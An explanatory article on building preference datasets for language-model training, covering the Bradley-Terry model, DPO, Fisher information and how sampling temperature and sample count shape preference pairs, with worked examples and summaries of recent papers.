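# Self-generated responses in preference datasets: sampling temperature and the choice of model that writes the responses

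## How preference data are made and what one comparison can teach

A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more responses and a judgement of which response is better. Developers of large language models use these datasets late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to follow instructions by imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Training on them shifts the model towards some of the answers it can already produce and away from others. Comparisons suit this purpose because people can often pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write an excellent one.

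People did all the judging for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, but models wrote the responses they ranked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs, and that the rankings covered some 33,000 training prompts. Most of the ranked outputs came from versions of the model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. In many later datasets a model also does the judging, so what the data contain depends largely on which models the developer samples from and how.

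### From a prompt to a labelled pair

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." The model being trained is called the policy. Any model that writes responses for the dataset is called a generator, and the policy can be its own generator.

A generator writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the usual one, in which uᵢ is the score of token i and t is the sampling temperature:

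P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 0.87. At 2, it falls to 0.51, and the last token's probability doubles to 0.19. Many developers add top-p truncation, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, this would remove the third token in the example. Raising the temperature makes responses to the same prompt differ more, but usually lowers their quality somewhat.

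Four samples for the sky prompt might look like this. Response A explains correctly, clearly and warmly that air scatters blue light more than red. B is as correct and clear but reads like a textbook. C is correct and friendly but muddled. D says in one clear, flat sentence that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, which is wrong.

If the policy wrote all four, the data are self-generated, or on-policy. The term covers responses from the policy itself and from the checkpoint where its preference training starts. Responses from any other model, or from people, are off-policy. Researchers disagree about whether the starting checkpoint's responses count as on-policy. *SimpleMix* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) counts them, but notes that the traditional reinforcement learning literature counts only samples from the current policy. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues,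 2025) defines on-policy responses as those the developer generates during the training loop, as opposed to a static dataset. The difference between these definitions is small at the first training step, when the policy and the checkpoint are the same model, and grows as training moves the policy away from the text it started with.

Off-policy data can come from many different models. The 63,967 prompts in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) have become a common starting point for experiments. For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool of 17, from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. It also gave each model a randomly drawn principle to follow, such as honesty or helpfulness, to make the answers differ further. A more recent pipeline, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), draws on 30 open-weight models from 12 families.

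Next, a labeller decides which responses are better. The labeller may be a person, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is trained to give each response a score that predicts preference. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score all 255,864 responses in their dataset. Li and Khashabi used a 27-billion-parameter reward model. In their self-generated condition, an 8-billion-parameter policy answered each UltraFeedback prompt several times at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. A prompt with one chosen and one rejected response is called a preference pair.

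### From pairs to a trained policy

Most methods that learn from such pairs rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward, a number that stands for its quality in the labeller's eyes, and that the labeller's choice depends on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r₁ and r₂ are their rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the four sky answers have rewards of 5 for A, 4 for B, 4 for C and 1 for D. Then A beats B with probability 0.73 and D with probability 0.98, while B beats C with probability 0.5. Adding ten to all four rewards would not change these probabilities. The difference in reward between the chosen and the rejected response is the quality gap, which papers also call the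 "reward margin" or "delta". Developers train a reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula.

Labellers often rank more than two responses at once. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is six for the four sky answers and 36 for nine responses. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine responses per prompt to save time. When they shuffled the resulting pairs into one large dataset, each response appeared in K − 1 separate pairs, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all pairs from one prompt together as a single item, which also saved computation because the reward model had to process each response only once.

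The overfitting came from treating pairs from one ranking as separate evidence. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this by giving a probability to the ranking as a whole. It treats the labeller as picking the best response from the full set, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the responses not yet picked. For the order A, B, C, D, the three steps have probabilities of 0.57, 0.49 and 0.95, and their product is about 0.26. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on reward learning with vision-language models, notes that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that,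 when reward is linear in known features, fitting split pairs and fitting whole rankings both converge on the true reward as data accumulate, but the estimate from whole rankings has smaller variance.

Many recipes keep only one pair per prompt, and the rule for choosing it determines the quality gap. Pairing the best response with the worst always gives A against D in the example, a gap of 4. UltraFeedback's usual rule pairs the best response with a random one of the other three, which gives an average gap of 2 for the sky prompt.

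The policy can now learn from the pairs. In the older procedure, developers first train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two steps into one method, DPO. They began with the goal of the older procedure, which is to raise the average reward of the policy's responses while holding the policy close to a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy that meets this goal best has a known form:

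π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, the ideal probability π of response y to prompt x is the probability that the reference model π_ref gives it, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward r(x, y). The number β controls how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also works in reverse and expresses the reward through the policy:

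r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the difference r₁ − r₂ that Bradley-Terry needs. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( β log( πθ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( πθ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

Here πθ is the policy with adjustable parameters θ, y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and log is the natural logarithm. Each ratio is the probability the policy gives a response divided by the probability the reference model gives it. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss for every pair is log 2, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss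 falls to 0.626 for a β of 0.1.

This expression doesn't include the labeller's scores, so a narrow win and an overwhelming one enter the loss in the same way. The size of the gap affects the loss only through the texts themselves.

DPO, as its inventors describe it, is a self-generated method in the wider sense, because its first step is to sample both responses from the reference model. But they expected people to want to reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote a dataset's responses is not available, they suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses, to narrow the mismatch between that model and the text in the pairs.

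### How much information one comparison carries

Fisher information is the standard statistical measure of how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity: the more information, the smaller the variance of a good estimate in a large sample. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to preference data. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, so that learning what the labeller values means estimating the weights. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the lists of feature values for two responses, and p is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first one wins, a comparison between them carries the information

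p(1 − p)(φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

The product (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ is a square table of the products of every pair of feature differences. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.) If the two responses have the same value for a feature, that feature's row and column are all zeros. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome. It is largest, at 0.25, when the rewards are equal, and falls to 0.197 at a reward difference of 1 and 0.018 at a difference of 4.

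The sky answers illustrate both factors. Suppose each answer scores 0 or 1 on correctness, clarity and warmth, with weights of 3, 1 and 1. These weights give the earlier rewards of 5, 4, 4 and 1.

| Pair | Features on which the responses differ | Reward difference | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | warmth | 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| A and C | clarity | 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| B and C | clarity, warmth (in opposite directions) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
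| B and D | correctness | 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| C and D | correctness, warmth; clarity the other way | 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| A and D | correctness, warmth | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

Asking labellers to compare A with B a million times would establish only the weight of warmth. Comparing B with C, the pair with the most uncertain winner, would establish only the difference between the weights of clarity and warmth. A labeller who cares a great deal about both and one who cares slightly about both would choose B with the same probability. Each comparison gives information about only one direction in the space of weights, so learning three weights requires comparisons in at least three independent directions.

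This imaginary labeller gives correctness the most weight, but that weight is the hardest to estimate because only the pairs with D provide information about it, and D loses nearly every time. Estimating it from B against D would take more than four times as many comparisons as estimating the weight of warmth from A against B. Shen and colleagues compare such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

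A more useful pair would trade correctness against clarity and warmth. An answer that is correct but muddled and cold has a reward of 3, and one that is wrong but clear and warm has a reward of 2. All three features differ, the gap is only 1, and p(1 − p) is back at 0.197. The labeller's choice gives evidence of how much the labeller values correctness relative to the other two features. The four original samples contain no such pair, so more labelling of them could not provide this evidence.

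By this formula, the most informative pairs have a moderate quality gap. Responses that differ more in their features tend to differ more in reward too, so one factor in the formula tends to shrink as the other grows. With a single feature of weight 1, the reward difference d equals the feature difference, and the information is d² · p(1 − p). This is 0 for identical responses, 0.20 at a difference of 1 and 0.42 at 2. It peaks at 0.44 near 2.4, then drops to 0.28 at 4 and 0.02 at 8.

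Shen and colleagues tested the idea for choosing which pairs to label. Their rule picks the set of pairs whose summed information has the largest determinant, a number that stays small unless the information spreads over all the features. In tests with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the rule produced better and more stable reward models than six of seven alternatives, including picking the pairs with the most uncertain winner or the largest predicted gap. The seventh, a version of the same rule that also counts earlier data, performed about as well. Other reward models supplied the labels in place of humans throughout. The features were the outputs of a network's last hidden layer rather than nameable qualities like warmth, and the researchers caution that the method depends on those outputs being informative.

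### What the formula leaves out

Fisher information measures how precisely the data determine the labeller's weights, whatever those weights are. If a judge favours long answers regardless of content, length is a feature with a positive weight, and a more informative dataset gives a more accurate estimate of that bias. The formula also assumes that all labellers share one set of weights. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Bradley-Terry treats the remaining disagreement as chance, although some of it may reflect lasting differences in taste. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey that recommends Fisher information as a basis for choosing pairs, lists diverse preferences as a separate challenge.

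Cui and colleagues took several precautions against inconsistent scoring by GPT-4, which judged the responses. It scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, on written scales from 1 to 5. It saw all four responses to a prompt at once and had to give reasons for its scores. These precautions make the scores more consistent, but the scores can still be biased.

The UltraFeedback pool also includes models of different sizes from the same family, so that one style appears in both good and bad answers. Models from one family tend to share a style, and if the family with the most recognisable style also gave the best answers, style and quality would always differ together. The comparisons would then give information about the sum of the two weights in the formula, but not about each weight separately, so the trained model might learn the style instead of the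 quality.

A precise reward estimate can also lead to a poor policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward can stay a fixed amount below the optimum however many comparisons there are, even when the usual estimate converges on the true reward in the directions that the data cover. The policy chooses among all responses, including kinds that rarely occur in the data, where there are too few comparisons to correct an overestimate. The proof concerns constructed worst cases with linear rewards. In the same setting, a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the estimated reward of poorly represented responses, avoids this failure.

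Finally, besides estimating rewards, DPO raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text. Its update gives more weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards put in the wrong order, but at the first step every pair has the same weight. A labeller's verdict that A beats D is predictable and carries almost no Fisher information, but training on it still makes the policy more likely to write a correct, friendly explanation and less likely to claim that the sky reflects the sea.

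Melikidze and colleagues report results that partly fit this account. Their system predicts the reward of 30 candidate responses per prompt, with an uncertainty for each prediction, and sends one pair to a language model for judging. Two rules that favour a large predicted gap in reward produced better datasets than a rule that picks the pair whose outcome the system predicts least precisely. The large-gap rules also matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Their success conflicts with Shen and colleagues' finding that the largest predicted gaps are a poor guide. DPO cannot fully explain the advantage of these rules, because they also did better when the data were used to train reward models. The experiment did not test the Fisher formula directly, because it used the system's uncertainty about its own predictions, which can be high even when one response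 would nearly always be preferred. The results show at most that p(1 − p) alone is a poor measure of a pair's value for training.

These considerations affect three choices that a developer makes before labelling begins. The sampling temperature determines how much responses from one model differ, and so which features the labeller can compare. The choice of generator determines whether the pairs contain kinds of answer that the policy would rarely or never write, and whether style and quality vary independently. The third choice is the number of rounds. A developer can sample once from the starting checkpoint, or can train the policy, sample from the new version and label again. Further rounds keep the data close to what the policy currently writes, but they add no outside information if the policy is also the labeller.

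## Raising and lowering the temperature of a model's own samples

The sampling temperature is the easiest of the three choices to change because it is a single number in the generator's settings. Raising it makes samples more varied but usually worse, and both effects change the pairs the labeller sees.

### Three responses at three temperatures

Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in only three ways. Response A is ordinary, with quality 1, and the policy gives it with probability 0.80. B is better, with quality 2 and probability 0.15. C is bad, with quality −1 and probability 0.05. The developer draws two responses, and a labeller who makes no mistakes picks the better one. If both draws are the same response, there is nothing to compare.

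Dividing scores by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A real model does this separately for each token, but the example applies it to whole responses for simplicity.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.962 | 0.800 | 0.594 |
| Probability of B | 0.034 | 0.150 | 0.257 |
| Probability of C | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.149 |
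| Average quality of one draw | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Chance that two draws differ | 7% | 34% | 56% |
| Share of differing pairs that contain C | 10% | 28% | 45% |
| Average quality gap in differing pairs | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.59 |

At a temperature of 1, A is 5.3 times as likely as B. A temperature of 0.5 squares that ratio to 28, so nearly every draw is A and two draws are usually the same. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the original ratio, lowering it to 2.3. For 1,000 prompts like this one, the developer generates 2,000 responses at any temperature but gets 73 usable pairs at 0.5 and 559 at 2.

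The share of pairs with C rises because raising the temperature shrinks large ratios more than small ones. A is 16 times as likely as C at a temperature of 1, but only 4 times as likely at 2. Between these two temperatures, B's probability grows by a factor of 1.7 and C's by a factor of 3. The least likely responses gain the most, and these are often poor ones in a model that has already learned to follow instructions. B is an exception because it is a better answer that the policy seldom gives. Preference training needs such answers to improve the policy's usual behaviour.

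Training on pairs of A and B leads the policy to replace its usual answer with a better one. Training on pairs of A and C reinforces the usual answer and discourages one that the policy rarely gave anyway. Per 1,000 prompts, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 adds 66 pairs of A and B but 158 pairs that contain C.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that this change in the mix can matter however many pairs there are. The policy that DPO converges on depends on how the developer sampled the responses, unless the labeller's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose a group of labellers prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, each by two to one. Groups with mixed tastes can produce such cycles. No set of three rewards can reproduce one, so the fitted rewards are a compromise that favours the most common comparisons. At a temperature of 0.5, 90% of the usable pairs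 compare A with B, so the fit ranks B first, A second and C last. At a very high temperature, all three pairs are equally common, and the fit gives all three responses the same reward.

### Quality lost at high temperatures

A model applies the temperature at every token, so small changes accumulate over a long response. Suppose that at each step the model chooses between a good token and one that would spoil the answer, and that at a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001. Over 500 tokens, the spoiling token appears in about 3% of responses at a temperature of 0.7 and in 39% at 1. At 2, its probability rises to about 3% per step, so it appears in practically every response. Top-p truncation at 0.9 would remove it in all three cases, so a high temperature can have a much milder effect with truncation than without it.

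Li and Khashabi tested high temperatures to see whether more varied samples would improve a policy trained on its own responses. They sampled four responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts at each of three temperatures (1, 2 and 3). From each set of four, they paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest, then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. In another condition, they repeatedly asked the policy for a response that differed from its previous ones.

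They scored the results with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges a policy's answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the policy wins, corrected for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. They also averaged the policy's scores on eight benchmarks, seven that test knowledge and common sense and one that tests instruction-following.

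| Training data | Mean reward of the samples | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | n/a | 24.36 | 60.88 |
| T = 1 | −9.44 | 26.94 | 60.21 |
| T = 2 | −10.56 | 26.77 | 59.44 |
| T = 3 | −10.77 | 26.18 | 58.83 |
| Prompted for variety | −10.75 | 21.41 | 58.27 |

All three measures fall as the temperature rises, but the win rate falls by only 0.76 points between temperatures 1 and 3, or about six of the 805 prompts. With this many prompts, a win rate near 27% has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, although testing every policy on the same prompts makes comparisons somewhat more precise. The benchmark average falls by 1.38 points and is below the starting model's at all three temperatures. In the main experiment, self-generated data at a temperature of 0.7 gave a win rate of 27.28% and a benchmark average of 62.09. These results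 fit the trend, but Li and Khashabi do not give the number of samples per prompt in that experiment, so the comparison is rough.

They also report a top-p of 0.9 for the samples at temperature 0.7 but give no value for the sweep, so it is unclear whether the sweep measured the effect of temperature on the full vocabulary or, with truncation on, on a shortlist of likely tokens.

Li and Khashabi conclude that diversity does not help if it makes the samples low-quality. The table supports part of this, since the extra variety brought no gain. But mean reward cannot fully explain the results, because the samples at a temperature of 3 and those from the variety prompt have almost the same mean reward, while the win rates of the policies trained on them differ by nearly five points. The way a response differs from the policy's usual answer also seems to matter.

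Two papers from 2026 measured how temperature affects a model's answers, but did not use the answers to build preference pairs. *MATO* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards a user's mix of goals while it generates a response. The average reward of the responses fell from 0.3312 at a temperature of 0 to 0.3202 at 0.3, 0.3052 at 0.7 and 0.2984 at 1.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a small model that continued Shakespeare's sonnets. The score was the overlap of short character sequences with the original text, averaged over 20 random seeds. It was lowest at a temperature of 0.5, where the continuations were often repetitive. It peaked near 1.5 and became unstable at 2. According to the paper, using a top-p of 0.9 kept very unlikely tokens out at 1.5. Overlap with Shakespeare is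 a poor measure of what a labeller would prefer, but the result shows that cautious sampling can lower scores on some tasks.

### Contrast lost at low temperatures

Below a temperature of 1, the main difficulty is that the samples become too similar. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how several properties of the data changed between temperatures of 0.5 and 0.8. They generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and worst. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the first four tokens of each response and the policy, Gemma-2-9B-it, wrote the rest, so these were not purely the policy's own samples.

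One of the measures is a consistency weight, which the team adopted from earlier work. It shows how typical a response is of what the policy would write:

w = exp( (1/n) Σₜ log( π(yₜ) / Σᵥ π(v)² ) )

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, and π(yₜ) is the probability the policy gives the token at step t, given everything before it. The sum Σᵥ π(v)² runs over the vocabulary and equals the average probability of a token that the policy samples at a temperature of 1. Dividing by this sum adjusts for the difference between steps with one obvious continuation and steps with many. If every step of a long response had three possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the weight would average about 1.12 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.81 at 1 and 0.52 at 2. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a policy's own responses usually scored above 0.9 and those of other models below 0.6.

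| Temperature | Mean reward | Quality gap | Consistency weight | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1498 | 0.0148 | 0.91 | 70.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.1498 | 0.0153 | 0.90 | 71.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1498 | 0.0157 | 0.88 | 72.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.1497 | 0.0162 | 0.86 | 70.6 |

The mean reward hardly changes, so raising the temperature within this range barely lowers quality. The gap between the best and worst response grows by about 9%, while consistency falls. Wang and colleagues argue that responses at 0.5 are too alike for the policy to learn much from them, and that those at 0.8 are too far from what it would normally write. This would explain the peak at 0.7. But the highest and lowest win rates are only 1.8 points apart, and the consistency weight and the gap between responses both change steadily with temperature, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

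Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, give a different reason for preferring low temperatures. They borrow the idea of a hard negative, a wrong document that looks relevant, from research on search engines. A search model learns more from a hard negative than from a wrong document on another subject, and they argue that a policy likewise learns more from a rejected response close to what it should have written.

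They tested this by training Mathstral-7b-it, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, for three rounds with DPO on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The chosen response was always correct. The rejected response came from one of four sources, listed here from easiest to hardest: a response to an unrelated prompt, a response to a different mathematics problem, an incorrect answer to the same problem sampled at a temperature of 1, and an incorrect answer sampled at 0.7. The harder the rejected responses were, the better the final model did.

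A plausible explanation is that mistakes at different temperatures have different causes. At 0.7, a wrong answer usually reflects an error the policy makes often, while at 1 more of the errors come from sampling an unlikely token. Discouraging a frequent error should improve later answers more than discouraging a rare one. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect in the three-response example, where at 0.5 the rejected response is the policy's usual answer in 90% of the usable pairs.

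Lowering the temperature stops helping when the responses become too similar. In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it and Mistral-7b-it for three rounds at various temperatures, with an open-weight language model as the AlpacaEval judge. Lower temperatures gave better policies down to about 0.9 for Gemma and 1 for Mistral, but results got worse below these values. Jin and colleagues report that below a threshold that varies by model, repeated samples are largely identical and cannot serve as preference pairs. A reward model may still give two such responses slightly different scores, but the difference is a poor indication of quality. Near-identical pairs can also make DPO lower the probability of the chosen text.

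These thresholds are higher than the best temperature in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and they are not fixed even for one model. In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues searched temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 and settled on 0.8 for Mistral-7b-it, which is below the threshold of 1 from their temperature experiment. The number of samples may explain the difference, because a larger set of responses is more likely to include two that differ. The main experiments drew ten responses per prompt. The paper doesn't give the number for the temperature experiment, but several of its other experiments with pairwise training drew only two. The loss functions also differed, so the number of samples may not be the reason.

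### Drawing more samples from each prompt

Drawing more responses is another way to find uncommon ones. In the three-response example, four draws at a temperature of 1 include the better answer B 48% of the time and the bad answer C 19% of the time. Twenty draws at 0.5 include B 50% of the time and C only 7% of the time, but the developer has to generate five times as many responses.

The best temperature depends on how many samples are drawn. Jin and colleagues measured how often at least one of N answers to a mathematics problem was correct. Low temperatures worked best for a single answer and high temperatures for more than ten. A single answer should be the policy's most reliable one, but a larger set can include some failures if its answers are also more varied.

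Changing the temperature helps some prompts more than others. If one sample succeeds with probability P, at least one of K samples succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)ᴷ. Suppose a better temperature multiplies P by 1.5 and the developer draws ten samples. For a prompt with a P of 0.1, the chance of at least one success rises from 65% to 80%. For a P of 0.001, it rises only from 1.0% to 1.5%, and for a P of 0.6, it is already above 99.9%. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) uses the term "Goldilocks sampling effect" for this pattern, in which the choice of sampling method matters most for questions whose difficulty is on the same scale as the number of samples. Because questions of similar difficulty tend to share good temperatures, the paper concludes that one well-tuned temperature is often enough and that mixing several adds little. It studies answers from finished models, where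 only the best sample counts. A preference pair also needs a rejected response, and the formula does not measure how useful that response will be.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose the preferred and rejected responses when many samples are available. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two versions each of Llama 3 and Mistral. Each model answered UltraFeedback prompts between 5 and 200 times at a temperature of 0.8, and ArmoRM scored the answers. When the researchers followed the usual rule of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, more samples did not reliably improve results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 45.23% with 5 samples, 46.88% with 20, 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% in a further test with 400.

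To find a better rule, they treated the rewards for each prompt as normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They took the responses whose rewards were closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, along with those that had the lowest and highest rewards. These seven points give 21 possible pairings of a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. They built a dataset from each pairing and trained all four models on every dataset, which produced 84 policies.

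The pairing of μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ won in most cases. With 200 samples per prompt, it gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%. The results with 400 samples show how much depends on the rejected response:

| Rejected response | Win rate (%) with the maximum as chosen | Win rate (%) with μ + 2σ as chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| μ − σ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
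| μ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| μ + σ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42 | n/a |

Pairs of two good responses did badly, as expected if DPO needs a clear contrast. Pairs with the minimum as the rejected response also did badly, although they had the largest quality gap. The choice mattered much less between these extremes. With the maximum as the chosen response, any rejected response from μ − 2σ to μ gave a win rate within a point of the best.

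If rewards are normally distributed, about 2.3% of responses fall below μ − 2σ, or roughly 9 in 400. The response nearest that point is already among the worst few, so it is surprising that using the very worst instead lowers performance by 7 to 11 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. As a developer draws more samples, the extremes lie further from the typical response. Under the same normal assumption, the average distance between the best and worst grows from 2.3σ with 5 samples to 5.5σ with 200, which makes the two easy to tell apart. Training loss fell lower for the best-against-worst pairs than for any other tracked pairing that included the best response, but the resulting policies were worse.

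They put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and show mathematically that the loss flattens as the gap between the scores widens. The actual DPO loss does not contain those scores, so the argument works only if the policy quickly learns to separate the extreme pairs, which shrinks each pair's influence on the update. The low training loss suggests that the policy does learn this quickly.

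The three-response example points to another possible reason. With 5 draws at a temperature of 1, the best-against-worst rule pairs B with A for 45% of prompts and B with C for 11%. With 50 draws, it pairs B with C for 92%. The usual answer A, which training should replace, then rarely appears in the pairs, so the policy mainly learns to prefer the good answer B to C, which it hardly ever gave.

To address this in practice, Xiao and colleagues choose the best of all the samples but reject the worst of only five random ones. In the example with 50 draws, this rule would nearly always choose B, and it would reject A for about 77% of prompts and C for the rest. In their experiments with the rule, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The rule also worked with a second reward model. The team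 describes the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but in a normal distribution it averages about μ − 1.2σ. The difference may not matter much, since the results for μ − σ and μ − 2σ are close.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Xiao and colleagues list an earlier result in which other researchers reached 48.2% with the same Llama model, using ordinary DPO and only five samples. That is three points higher than Xiao and colleagues got with the same procedure, and within a point of what they got with 400 samples and the highest-reward response as the chosen one. They also sampled only at a temperature of 0.8. A higher temperature would probably lower the mean reward and spread the rewards out, so a response at μ − 2σ would have a lower absolute reward, and the best pairing might change.

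### The best temperature changes during training

A temperature that suits the starting model may not suit the trained one. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Llama 2*, a paper on Meta's open-weight chat models. In part of their training, they sampled many answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best temperature for drawing between 10 and 100 answers was 1.2 to 1.3. They concluded that developers need to readjust the temperature as training proceeds.

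Training tends to concentrate probability on the responses it rewards. Suppose it changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.962, 0.034 and 0.004. The trained policy at a temperature of 1 then behaves like the original at 0.5, and two draws differ only 7% of the time. In this case, sampling the trained policy at 2 restores the original probabilities.

This works only because the training in the invented example squared every ratio. Temperature widens or narrows the differences between probabilities but never changes their order. If training has made a good alternative less likely than several bad ones, then raising the temperature will still produce each of the bad ones more often than the good one.

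*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) measured how far temperature can undo such a loss of variety. The experiments used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. On MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark, the share of three-sample groups containing answers with different rewards fell from 45.4% before GRPO training to 10.8% after it. If a developer drew three samples per prompt from the trained model, all three would have the same reward for about nine prompts in ten, leaving no difference in reward to label.

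The paper then raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 and compared GRPO with its own method, which trains a policy to produce varied candidates. It compared them by the reward of the best of 30 candidates. On MuSiQue, the higher temperature improved both methods by about 0.02, so the gap between them stayed near 0.08. The average reward of a single GRPO answer remained 0.735, so the extra randomness did no visible harm there, but it restored little useful variety. On a second benchmark, EUREQA, the gap narrowed from 0.034 to 0.014.

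## When varied wording does not bring varied values: the Community Alignment dataset

A higher temperature makes a model's responses vary more, but they may still not differ in ways that matter to labellers. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that speaks to their faith, others a secular one. If every sampled reply is secular, labellers can pick the warmest or the clearest, but their choices cannot show which of them would have preferred a religious reply. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) use this example to explain the design of Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta. Before collecting it, they compared the values that people prefer in chatbot answers with the values that models express.

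### What people chose and what models wrote

The comparison uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority, national pride) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (putting economic and physical security first) to self-expression values (such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in public decisions).

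The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts from a pool of 60 everyday requests, such as productivity tips or a funny wedding toast, and chose among four short responses to each, all by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was the model's default answer. For the other three, the researchers prompted the model for responses that varied in values and picked by hand one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced response. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

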